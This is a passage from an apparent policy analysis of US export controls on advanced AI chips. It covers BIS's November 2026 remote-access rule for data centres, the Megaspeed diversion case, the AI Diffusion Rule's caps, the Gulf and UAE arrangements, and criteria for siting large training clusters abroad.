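BIS's reading of the October 2023 rule adds a second test: whether a restricted-country company has remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. This test has no minimum size, so the two tests can give opposite answers. In these examples the customer is Chinese-owned and all the chips are H100s:

| Chips rented to the customer | TPP | Share of each site | Over 12 million TPP? | More than half of a site? |
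|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 of 2,000 at one site | 6.3 million | 20% | No | No |
| 400 of 2,000 at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million | 20% | Yes | No |
| 400 of 600 at one site | 6.3 million | 67% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 of 20,000 at one site | 15.8 million | 5% | Yes | No |

The 600-chip site may well face the hardest review of the four. BIS decides case by case under the new section, but it usually presumes denial when the chips are for a company from a restricted country.

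According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*, Nvidia told data centre operators in early November 2026 that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. That advice fits only the older test. An operator with 2,000 H100s could follow it and still rent 800 of them, totalling over 12 million TPP, to one Chinese customer.

#### Intermediaries

The new section covers access provided "to or for" a restricted-country company, which includes access through a reseller. If a Singapore company with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand and sublets them to a developer in Beijing, the Thai data centre has indirectly provided the developer with access. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore advises companies to ask who benefits from the computing as well as who signs the contract.

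Holland & Knight report that, in the preamble, BIS also means to cover a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the data centre to train models for a restricted-country company, or that supplies such a company with models. The restricted-country company would not have to use the data centre itself. A Thai start-up that trains a model on 1,000 rented H100s and sells it to a Chinese retailer seems to fall within this reading. It is much less clear how BIS would treat a start-up that publishes its model for anyone to download, since some of those who download it will be in China. Few data centres now ask customers who will buy their models, and a customer may not know when it signs the lease.

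#### Commercial recommender systems

The exception for recommender systems lets a Chinese online shop rent any number of chips abroad to choose which products to show customers, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS.

The exception covers only systems designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and it excludes systems that generate new content. If the shop also uses the same rented chips overnight to write product descriptions, the exception no longer covers it.

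A data centre cannot easily see what a customer's chips are computing. If a customer says its 5,000 chips are ranking shoes for an online shop, the data centre will mostly have to take its word for it, and a customer that wanted to train a large language model would have an obvious reason to say the same.

### When the data centre will not answer

A seller can ask these questions and still not get answers, because many operators, like those in Malaysia, have signed confidentiality agreements or do not know who uses the machines they house. Before November 2026, the seller could hope to benefit from not knowing, because the end-use rules depend on what it knows.

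BIS has now largely ruled out that defence. It expects the seller to obtain and keep information about how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to produce it. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller can rebut the presumption by resolving the doubt before shipping, perhaps with evidence from the tenants. Otherwise it must get a licence or give up the sale.

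The presumption applies even when a data centre is unable, rather than unwilling, to answer questions about its customers. This is hard on honest operators whose existing contracts forbid them to name their tenants, although they can include disclosure clauses in future leases. A more lenient rule would have been easy to abuse, because any operator with something to hide could sign a confidentiality agreement and use it as a reason not to answer.

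A customer who won't answer questions is also easier to deal with than one who lies. In the Singapore fraud case, the defendants allegedly gave their suppliers clear but false answers about who would use the servers. A seller with a complete and convincing file from its customer has probably done what BIS asks, even if the file turns out to be false. Any later check of the file depends on audits and inspections.

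Even when no licence is needed, the seller must warn the recipient, in writing or otherwise, that changing to a prohibited use later will require permission from BIS and that the recipient must follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. BIS can also tell a particular company that specified items need a licence because of the risk of prohibited use, whatever the company's own checks found.

### Changes after installation and the February deadline

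The duty continues after delivery. An operator can cross the threshold when it takes on a new tenant or when an existing tenant changes owner. Suppose an Indonesian software company rents 1,000 H100s in Jakarta, and a group in Shanghai buys the company. Its ultimate parent is now in China, so the data centre is providing a restricted-country company with 15.8 million TPP without having changed anything itself. An operator that checked its tenants only when they signed would not find out about the change of ownership.

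The risk is greatest for operators just under the threshold. An operator that rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies has room for 57 more, and one tenant's request for extra capacity could use that up.

BIS gives data centres that were already over the threshold before the rule appeared 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An operator that applies before the deadline could still miss it if officials are slow to decide. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

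### The exemption for American companies

In the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks, the exemption for recipients with an American headquarters or parent depends on the supplier's monthly reports. If a supplier ships servers to an American cloud company's data centre in Johor on 12 January 2027, its report is due on 1 February, the first business day of the next month. National Law Review list what the report has to contain:

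- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the export classification, product name and stock number
- the TPP, quantity and date.

There are sensible reasons to treat American companies differently. BIS can demand records from a parent company in Seattle and penalise it in an American court without help from Malaysian officials. A large American cloud company would also lose a great deal if BIS cut off its supply of chips. And officials can compare the monthly reports, which list what went where, with what they find on a visit.

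However, American ownership is weaker evidence of honesty than the exemption implies. Several of the smuggling cases described earlier began with people at American companies, including a server builder and a small equipment supplier. As the law firms describe it, the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, with no minimum size or trading history. A newly formed company in Florida with a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would seem to qualify, and its deliveries would appear in the reports only after the chips had arrived.

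Operators in the five countries can fairly complain that the exemption favours their American competitors. A Malaysian cloud company that wants 2,000 chips to serve local hospitals has to wait for a licence and may not get one, while an American company can install the same chips in Malaysia and sign up the hospitals in the meantime. Even if BIS approves every application, the delay may lead customers to choose the American company.

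The advantage does not extend to serving Chinese customers from those sites. WilmerHale points out that the data centre control has no exception for American operators, so an American company in Johor needs a licence above 12 million TPP, just as a Malaysian company would.

Data centres inside the United States have an advantage under the new section, which applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Chips installed in Texas have not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the rule does not, by its terms, cover computing power rented from a site in the United States. A Chinese developer turned away in Johor could ask an American company for the same capacity in Texas, unless some other rule bars that customer. BIS may accept this because American authorities can watch a domestic data centre more closely and order it to stop. An operator in Johor will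 see it as protection for American business, and it is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows how much depends on who uses the chips. On paper it was an ordinary buyer, a cloud provider ordering hardware for data centres in Southeast Asia. The suspicions are that some of its chips were later moved to China and that Chinese companies used its chips remotely. Such remote use appeared lawful for most of the period.

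The main evidence for physical diversion is that Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more graphics processors than Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Neither Nvidia nor the American officials who inspected the Malaysian site found conclusive evidence that the missing chips had gone to China. BIS officials also visited the company in Singapore in June 2025, with its consent. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

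BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after the Singapore visit. To list a company, BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or is likely to become so. This is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and no court has tested the evidence. Investigations in Singapore and Malaysia continue. No one has proven that the missing chips reached China or, if they did, that Megaspeed knew.

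The evidence on renting is more direct, although it is incomplete as well. Reuters obtained contracts between Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, including the order for 440 systems described earlier. If these were 72-chip racks of Nvidia's B200, each would score about 2.6 million TPP, and the order would come to

440 × 2,592,000 = 1.14 billion TPP

or 95 times the new threshold. Alibaba's headquarters are in China, so under the present rule the supplier would need a licence before shipping hardware for such a contract. When the parties signed, Alibaba's subsidiary could not have bought the racks without a licence, but it appeared free to rent them. The documents do not establish that Megaspeed delivered the systems or who used them.

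An inspector can learn little about who is using the machines by counting them, because the racks would look the same whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese developer was logged in. The inspector would need to see the customer contracts and usage records. Under the November rule, Megaspeed's suppliers would have had to ask about those customers before each sale. An answer naming Alibaba would have triggered the licence requirement, and a refusal to answer would have triggered the presumption of knowledge, but a false answer might still have got the chips delivered.

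### Whether BIS may control a service

BIS's authority over remote access is open to challenge, though some parts of the rule are easier to defend than others. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology, and renting out computing power moves none of these. BIS previously held that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

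BIS has tried to avoid the problem by attaching the control to the chips. It calls the new section "a logical extension of existing controls", which is a fairly strong argument when applied to a seller about to ship hardware. BIS has long required licences for ordinary goods when the seller knows they are going to a weapons programme, and the new section does the same for chips going to a particular kind of data centre. The seller is exporting something, and the service only determines whether that export needs a licence.

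The argument is weaker when an operator that already has the chips signs up a new tenant. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use, and that wording can be read to cover a new tenant. But the operator has not moved its chips and is still renting them out. BIS said for years that such a provider transfers nothing to the user, so it now has to explain why adding a customer is a transfer. Wiley read the rule as narrowing the old position without entirely overturning it.

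The legal theory behind the deadline is weakest for services already running on 19 November 2026. Those chips have not changed location or use, so there is no obvious transfer for BIS to license. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. This may be why BIS chose to threaten operators with restrictions on future exports, which it can impose through its undisputed power over new shipments. Most operators will need new chips within a few years, so the threat should work even if the legal theory is unsound.

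#### The claim that the duty dates from 2023

BIS also maintains that some rentals were always unlawful. It states in the preamble that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments in which the restricted-country company is the recipient. Its argument depends on the word "for". A data centre in Johor where a single Chinese tenant uses every chip is, in a natural sense, built for that tenant, even if a Malaysian company owns it.

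That reasoning is less persuasive when the tenant rents a smaller share of the site. The phrase "for an entity" gives no percentage, so an operator that rented 55% of its site to a Chinese company in 2024 could not have learned of the 50% threshold from it. It could, however, have found two advisory opinions that treated the service as outside the rules. Wiley state that, before November 2026, American export controls did not bar data centres from providing this kind of remote access.

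The guidance BIS issued earlier in 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. It allowed operators to keep using their chips only if their activities were consistent with the EAR, and the dispute is over whether renting to Chinese companies was.

An operator in this position has to decide before February whether to disclose the rentals to BIS voluntarily. BIS advises disclosure, and it usually reduces a penalty, but it also means conceding a violation that the operator may have good grounds to deny. If the operator does not disclose and applies for a licence to continue its services, the application will probably describe the same rentals to BIS.

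#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove most of the doubt by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, but only the House has passed it. If the bill isn't enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS lobbied for the bill, but critics of the rule can use the bill against the agency. WilmerHale notes that Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority, which implies that BIS lacked that authority. BIS can answer that legislatures often pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has, and that courts give little weight to bills that fail.

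It may be a long time before a court considers the question. Companies cannot bring most of the usual challenges to export rules, so an operator would probably have to wait until BIS penalised it and then raise the point in its defence. Few operators will want to try, because BIS can refuse them chips while the case goes on. A company planning a new site should assume that the threshold binds it and get written confirmation of who owns its tenants before it orders any hardware.

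## Conditions governments have set for large clusters abroad

A buyer can pass every check before a sale and still resell its chips or take on a barred tenant a year later. American officials have therefore tried to set conditions for large sites that last as long as the operator has the chips. Since 2024 they have written a scheme for approving data centres in advance, a worldwide system of caps and shares, separate deals with Gulf governments, and a draft rule that graded conditions by cluster size. No one ever had to comply with the caps, and the draft never became a rule, but both show what conditions officials thought a large cluster abroad would need.

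### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

A validated end user (VEU) is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled items, so its suppliers don't need a licence for each shipment. BIS already had such a programme for companies in China and India. An October 2024 rule added a version for data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo (Federal Register, 2024). An operator in Saudi Arabia could therefore apply, but one in Malaysia had no reason to, because its suppliers needed no licence at the time.

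BIS expected only about ten applications. As well as the usual company information, an applicant had to supply:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or something equally exceptional prevented it
- an account of its dealings with companies on the Entity List and the other main US sanctions and military lists
- the physical and network security at each site, and the rules for which employees could enter or log in
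- an information security plan, covering logging, staff vetting and the reporting of incidents
- a technology control plan stating how much computing power each use would need
- a description of its network and service providers
- a plan for keeping prohibited technology and vendors out of its supply chain
- its export control training and compliance procedures.

Officials can check an order against the technology control plan. If an operator applies for 20,000 chips and its plan assigns 2,000 to weather forecasting and 6,000 to a bank, officials can ask who will use the other 12,000.

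A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments judged each application. It considered the applicant's compliance record, its relationships with foreign companies, and the export controls of the country where the data centre stood. The host government also had to give Washington assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. A well-run company could therefore be rejected because the host government would not give those assurances.

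If the committee approved, BIS sent the operator a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions for that data centre. Its example conditions included barring anyone who worked for a company on the Entity List, admitting American inspectors, and not providing computing power above set thresholds to "entities or countries of concern". So BIS was prepared to limit the renting of computing power two years before its remote-access rule. It did not have to settle whether it could regulate renting in general, because the operator would have accepted the limit in exchange for getting supplies more easily.

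The operator could use the chips only at approved sites. It could move them between its own approved sites in the same country, but needed separate permission to sell them to a neighbour or ship them abroad.

Approved data centres had to report to BIS by 15 July on the first half of the year and by 15 January on the second. Each report covered the current inventory, the date and recipient of each delivery, how the operator was using its computing power, and what each customer was doing with its share.

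BIS could check part of this against reports from foreign suppliers, which had to state twice a year how many chips they had re-exported to each approved data centre. If a distributor in Singapore reported 8,000 chips and the data centre listed 7,400, BIS could ask about the other 600. The check would fail if the distributor and the data centre agreed on the same false figure. A dishonest operator could also report its full inventory accurately on 30 June, ship out 2,000 chips in July, and not have to file a false report until January.

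BIS required operators to allow on-site reviews because the reports needed checking. It could also suspend or revoke an approval. Revocation would stop further deliveries but would not recover chips already shipped.

### Caps and shares under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026. The rule's conditions are still the fullest American attempt to set how much computing power may go abroad and on what terms.

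The rule capped chip imports by each middle-tier country, meaning any country that was neither restricted nor one of the 18 low-risk destinations. It also gave companies ways to receive chips without an individual licence, depending on their size and where they were headquartered.

#### Small orders

The exemption for small orders, in BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), allowed one final buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year. At the H100's estimated score of 15,832, that comes to

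26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 = 1,699.1

or 1,699 chips. For the newer B300, with an estimated score of 54,000, the figure is 498.

A US Census Bureau notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, adds that the exemption did not cover sales through distributors and that buyers had to tell BIS when they reached the limit. Excluding distributors made sense because several smuggling cases allegedly involved resellers. But the limit applied to each buyer separately, so ten shell companies could have received a total of 16,990 H100s a year if nobody noticed they had the same owner.

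#### Universal and national approval

For larger buyers, BIS divided the data-centre VEU programme into universal and national status. According to JD Supra, a company headquartered in a low-risk destination could seek universal status, which let it build in most of the world. A company from a middle-tier country could seek national status, which covered data centres in one country. National status also required an agreement between the company's government and the United States, and BIS could revoke the status if either government withdrew.

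BIS limited where companies with universal status could put their computing power, counting the chips of parents and subsidiaries together. The limits for an American cloud company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s, or about 15.8 billion TPP, would have been:

| Location | Largest share allowed | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All countries outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| All middle-tier countries together | 25% | 250,000 |
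| Any one middle-tier country | 7% | 70,000 |

The company would have needed at least four middle-tier countries to use its full 250,000, because three countries at 70,000 each make only 210,000. For example, it could have put 70,000 each in Malaysia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and 40,000 in Thailand. That would have left 250,000 for places such as Japan and Britain, and 500,000 at home. A Japanese company of the same size would have faced the 25% and 7% limits but not the 50% one.

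Because the limits were shares, they favoured the largest companies. To put 200,000 H100-equivalents in one middle-tier country, a company would have needed

200,000 ÷ 0.07 = 2.86 million

in total, or about a seventh of the 20 million that chip companies are estimated to have sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. A small cloud company with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 in Malaysia, fewer than a local buyer with no special status could have imported under the small-order exemption.

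The share limits would have kept most large clusters in countries the US government trusted, and reduced the loss if one host government seized the chips or changed sides. BIS evidently considered seizure possible, because it also required approved companies to have procedures for preventing it. The limits would not have helped detect diversion, since the American company could have stayed within its 7% in Malaysia while renting all 70,000 chips to a customer the export controls were meant to exclude.

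#### Conditions on the site and its owners

To catch diversion, BIS relied on the other conditions for approved companies, which included ownership rules much stricter than the ultimate-parent test. A company had to report stakes held by anyone headquartered in a restricted country. The only exception was for stakes under 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, in companies listed on a stock exchange in a low-risk destination. A listed company worth $50 billion therefore had to report any such holder with a stake of 0.002% or more.

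Approved companies also had to stop depending on advanced AI chips made by firms from restricted countries. This would have made some diversion harder to hide, because a company that diverted Nvidia chips would have had no Chinese AI chips on site to replace them and keep its electricity reading steady. An operator could hide diversion this way under Malaysia's planned disclosure law.

The most important condition for a training cluster limited what it could be used for. A middle-tier country could have hosted a very large cluster, but an approved company would have needed permission from BIS to train the most powerful closed models there, or to train them anywhere for a customer headquartered in such a country. Without permission, the company could still have run such models there and adapted them, as long as the adaptation used no more than a quarter of the computing used in the original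 training. If a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, for example, a site in Brazil could have used up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to adapt it.

The security conditions went down to the design of the building:

- The data centre had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest level for cloud services that hold unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year.
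- Areas containing servers could have no windows, and the site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The operator had to install hardware and software to detect tampering.
- Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a restricted country could enter unescorted. Former employees of companies based there needed extra vetting.
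- The operator had to plan the security of each shipment with the chip supplier, count the chips on arrival, and report any theft or loss within 30 days.

Some of these conditions would have been expensive for an ordinary commercial operator, particularly the staffing rule in a country where many engineers have worked for Chinese companies. The conditions also protect against different risks. A windowless server hall, for example, helps keep spies out but does not stop an owner from renting to a barred customer.

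Companies had to report the number of chips at each site by 1 February and 1 August each year, including chips they had lost, damaged, moved or resold. Otherwise, an operator could have shipped out working chips and written them off as broken. If a company reported that 9% of the chips at one data centre had failed, compared with 3% at its other sites, an inspector would have known which site to visit. A company with universal status also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under that status.

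#### Why the conditions never applied

BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a year to comply with three of the security paragraphs. Shortly before the May deadline, BIS dropped enforcement and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports, promised a replacement. The text remained in the official online edition of federal regulations, the eCFR, whose *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* (2026) still listed the VEU guidelines on 17 July 2026.

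### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

The Trump administration planned to replace the caps with bilateral agreements, negotiating access to chips and export levels country by country, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, both middle-tier countries under the Diffusion Rule, were the first large test of this approach. President Trump was visiting the Middle East when the policy changed, and within hours Nvidia and AMD announced major deals to supply Saudi Arabia.

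The United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI the same month. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), BIS approved deliveries of AI chips and servers to the Emirati government and certain companies on condition that the UAE commit to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes similar terms in the licences that let the American chipmakers Nvidia and Cerebras supply Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Each country reportedly had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar it spent on AI infrastructure at home.

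Such a condition doubles the money a buyer has to raise. A Saudi company planning a $10 billion cluster in Riyadh would need to raise $20 billion. Tom's Hardware calculates that this effectively doubles the buyer's costs, but that is too strong, because the matching investment buys a data centre or a share of one, which can earn a return.

A requirement for matching investment in the United States is only indirectly connected with diversion. A small front company would struggle to meet it, and a large investor would own American assets that the US government could freeze if the investor broke its promises. But a rich buyer could meet the requirement in full and still rent its chips to a barred customer. The requirement would also shut out a university or hospital group that could afford one cluster but not a second investment abroad.

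### The draft rule of early 2026

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that circulates draft rules to other agencies for comment. The department was considering whether to turn its approach in the Gulf into a general one. Tom's Hardware, relaying Reuters, reports that the draft set conditions according to the number of Nvidia GB300 chips:

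- For up to 1,000 chips, exporters would get faster approval.
- For medium-sized clusters, the buyer would need pre-authorisation before it applied for a licence. It would have to disclose its business and how it used the site, and admit American inspectors.
- For 200,000 chips or more under one organisation in one country, the buyer would probably have to negotiate with the US government directly. Its own government would give national security assurances, and the buyer would have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

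If a GB300 has the same TPP as the B300, 54,000, the lowest threshold is 54 million TPP, or about 3,400 H100s. That is twice the yearly limit of the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption, but the draft offered only a faster licence, whereas exempt orders had not needed one.

The top threshold is 10.8 billion TPP, or about 680,000 H100s. A cluster of that size would have roughly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Under the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, a company would have needed the equivalent of almost 10 million H100s worldwide to build such a cluster in a single middle-tier country, which in practice ruled it out. The draft would have allowed it if the two governments could agree on terms.

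The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it had never got past an early stage. Tom's Hardware suspects that government officials disagreed over how to balance security against the spread of American technology. The department kept working on new export rules, but the rule it issued in November did not vary licensing or inspections by cluster size.

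### The July 2026 rule for the Emirates

BIS announced a rule specific to the UAE on 10 July 2026. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) explains that BIS moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4, two groups of countries of concern, to A:5, which includes close partners.

Under the October 2023 controls, a country in A:5 needs no licence for advanced chips. BIS made an exception for the UAE and kept the licence requirement, except for recipients on an approved list. The list has three kinds of member:

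- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
- G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and its cloud business Core42.

State-owned corporations and government contractors do not count as government agencies, so a state-owned oil company needs a licence to receive AI chips, while the Emirati armed forces do not.

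G42 and Core42 have approval for only 270 days. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) gives the expiry date as 6 April 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS and undergo its assessment. Nine months is short compared with the life of a data centre, so BIS can review both companies while they are still ordering chips, though it will have much less influence over chips that have already arrived.

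Licence-free delivery also requires both the company taking delivery and every end user to be on the list. If a cloud company's customers count as end users, Core42 could not rent chips it received this way to a private hospital in Dubai without further permission. If BIS treats Core42 itself as the only end user, the list does little to control who rents from Core42. The worldwide limit of 12 million TPP for restricted-country customers applies either way.

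Other private companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. BIS considers their compliance record, their ability to comply, and American security and foreign policy interests. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this process "undefined" and expects some private companies to see little benefit in the near term. Unlisted companies can still apply for an ordinary licence, which BIS reviews with a presumption of approval.

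The table compares the conditions in the three rules and the draft.

| Condition | Data-centre VEU, 2024 | AI Diffusion Rule VEU, 2025 (never enforced) | Draft rule, early 2026 (withdrawn) | UAE rule, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | None stated | For universal status: 25% of computing power in middle-tier countries, 7% in any one, and 50% abroad for US companies | Faster approval up to 1,000 GB300s; direct negotiation from 200,000 | None reported |
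| Owners and users | Applicant lists customers and dealings with sanctioned parties | Small stakes from restricted countries reported; limits on training in middle-tier countries | Buyer discloses its business and use of the site | Recipient and all end users on the approved list |
| Security | Plan for each site, with conditions set by letter | FedRAMP High, yearly outside certification, staff vetting, tamper detection | None reported | None reported |
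| Reporting | Twice a year, including inventory and customers | Twice a year, including losses and resales | Disclosure before a licence | None reported |
| Inspection | On-site reviews by US officials | Audits of records and sites | On-site inspections above 1,000 GB300s | None reported |
| Host government's promises | Assurances on safe and secure use | Agreement with the US for national status | Security assurances for the largest clusters | Prevention of diversion and misuse; matching investment in the US |
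| Source | Federal Register | BIS | Tom's Hardware | Mondaq |

Emirati sites may have guards and audits that the last column doesn't show, because individual agreements and licences may contain security terms that the governments have kept private. Outsiders, including a Malaysian operator who wants to know what the US government would accept, can't compare those terms with the ones BIS wrote in 2024 and 2025.

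### Diversion risk in the Gulf

BIS gave mostly diplomatic and commercial reasons for trusting the UAE. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that BIS cited decades of cooperation against Iran and Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026. It mentioned that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and has investments worth over $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also referred to the UAE's commitment to prevent chip diversion.

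There are stronger arguments for the policy. Only ten companies are approved as commercial recipients, so officials can follow each one closely, which they could not do with hundreds of small importers. Most of the ten are American companies that would lose far more from a ban on buying chips than they could earn from smuggling. Large clusters are also harder to move unnoticed than boxes in a distributor's warehouse. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is named as a transit country in any of the smuggling cases described earlier. However, advanced chips for both have needed a licence since October 2023, so there may have been fewer to divert.

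Supporters of the change also argue that restrictions did more harm than good. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in May 2025 that the administration wanted to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. Mondaq calls the UAE's old position a contradiction because the United States treated a country that was, on paper, a close security partner as a serious diversion risk. But the old country groups are poor evidence that it saw the UAE that way, because BIS did not design them around chip diversion.

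The policy's main weakness is that a military alliance is a poor guide to who rents a company's chips. An Emirati operator could support American strikes on Iran and still regard a Chinese AI developer as a profitable customer. For large clusters in the Gulf, renting to such customers is probably a bigger risk than smuggling, because the chips don't have to be moved. Public accounts of the July rule do not mention any reports on customers and usage like those in the 2024 programme.

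BIS also put G42 and Core42 on the list before they had gone through the assessment that other Emirati companies must pass to get the same benefit. On the public record, the two companies have the benefit for nine months before they have to prove themselves, though BIS may have examined them privately when it approved earlier deliveries.

BIS named Singapore a diversion risk in November, even though Singapore offered to facilitate American checks. The UAE, which had promised to prevent diversion, got better treatment in July. The two decisions are compatible, since Singapore has a public record of diverted servers and the UAE does not. But diversion alone does not explain the difference very well, and the UAE's investments and its help against Iran probably mattered a good deal.

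Saudi Arabia's treatment supports this reading. The country made a similar investment deal in 2025, but the July rule did not extend to it. If Saudi Arabia is still in the country groups it was in when BIS extended its controls in 2023, a Saudi buyer needs a licence for every order of advanced chips and has no approved list to join, though applications carry a presumption of approval. BIS has not published a comparison of diversion in the two countries that would justify treating them differently.

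### Getting advance approval today

The November 2026 rule rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including universal and national VEU status. National Law Review's list of the November rule's main changes includes the rescission and new licence requirements, but no worldwide scheme for advance approval. Companies are left with narrower routes that depend on who they are and where they want to build.

In the UAE, the approved list serves the purpose that validated end-user (VEU) status would have served. In the five countries named as diversion risks, American companies have an exemption with monthly reports that comes close to advance approval, but local operators have no equivalent.

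Microsoft could receive 5,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi without a licence, or in Johor subject to the monthly reports. For the same order, a private Emirati bank would have to join the approved list or have its supplier apply for a licence, which would probably be granted. A Malaysian cloud company would have to wait for case-by-case review.

It is unclear whether the 2024 data-centre programme still exists. BIS created it before the Diffusion Rule, which split it into universal and national status. Removing the rule could restore the 2024 version or leave data centres with no programme. An operator that wants to use the programme should get BIS to confirm in writing that it still exists before planning a site around it.

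If the programme has survived, it is the best route for an independent operator in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. It was open to data centres in any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except countries under arms embargoes, and these five have met that description since November. An operator in Johor could offer its customer list, inventory records and consent to inspections in return for deliveries without separate licences. Its government would also have to give Washington assurances, and Singapore and Malaysia have more reason to do so now than in 2024.

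A company can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion on how the rules apply to its plans. An opinion gives less protection than a licence or a place on an approved list, as cloud companies learned in November 2026 when BIS narrowed its older opinions on renting.

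## Drawing up siting criteria and comparing sites

No government publishes a full standard for where companies may build large training clusters. When the US Commerce Department authorised sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, it made approval depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that publishing them would give chipmakers and data centre operators the certainty they need to invest.

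The conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a written standard, but BIS never enforced them. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule also removed the data-centre validated end-user authorisation, so an operator in Johor can't use that programme instead.

An official can still assemble a standard from rules and proposals that each cover part of the problem. The important choice is which conditions should rule a site out and which can be weighed against its strengths. One way to divide them is this:

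| Criterion | Rules the site out | Can be weighed against other strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and customers | The operator cannot or will not identify them | Small, declared stakes held from restricted countries |
| Inspection | Officials cannot visit or see usage records | Travel time and notice before a visit |
| Model weights | Weaker security than the developer has at home, if the site will hold a leading closed model | Security at a site that holds only published models |
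| Power | Too little to run the chips delivered | Price, reliability and the date of later supply |
| Country's diversion risk | Arms embargo, or Macau | Any other rating |
| Seizure or change of government | Nothing by itself | Size of the cluster |
| Attack | Nothing by itself | Size of the cluster, and its defences |

### Conditions that rule a site out

A condition belongs in the middle column only if a site's other strengths could not make up for failing it. Ownership belongs there because the owner supplies most of the evidence on the other conditions, including the customer list and the electricity bills. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns that a signed statement from the buyer may not outweigh other warning signs, so an official should ask for company records and tenant contracts.

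An opinion article in the Washington Examiner goes further, proposing that any company receiving a large quantity of chips should cut its financial and ownership ties to China, Russia and other adversaries, and stop using Huawei's technology. This seems too strict as an automatic bar, because it would exclude a publicly listed operator in which a Chinese fund holds 0.5% and has no influence. An official can allow for a stake like that once the operator has declared it.

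Inspection belongs in the middle column because without it officials have to take every other answer on trust. They need to see the usage records as well as the building. Travel time matters less. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any sizeable cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Officials could still inspect a site 15 hours away, though it would be inconvenient.

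Power limits how many chips a site should receive. BIS treats it as a warning sign when a data centre cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space for the chips it has ordered. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a site with 60 megawatts can run only 40,000 of the chips in a 100,000-chip order. The other 60,000 would sit in boxes, as some equipment did at Megaspeed. An official can avoid this by licensing deliveries in stages as power becomes available.

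A country's diversion rating should rarely rule out a site, because it describes the average buyer there and good evidence about the site can outweigh it. Embargoed countries and Macau are exceptions because BIS presumes it will deny licenses for most shipments to them, and American officials would have little chance of inspecting a site in most of them.

### Model weights and RAND's security levels

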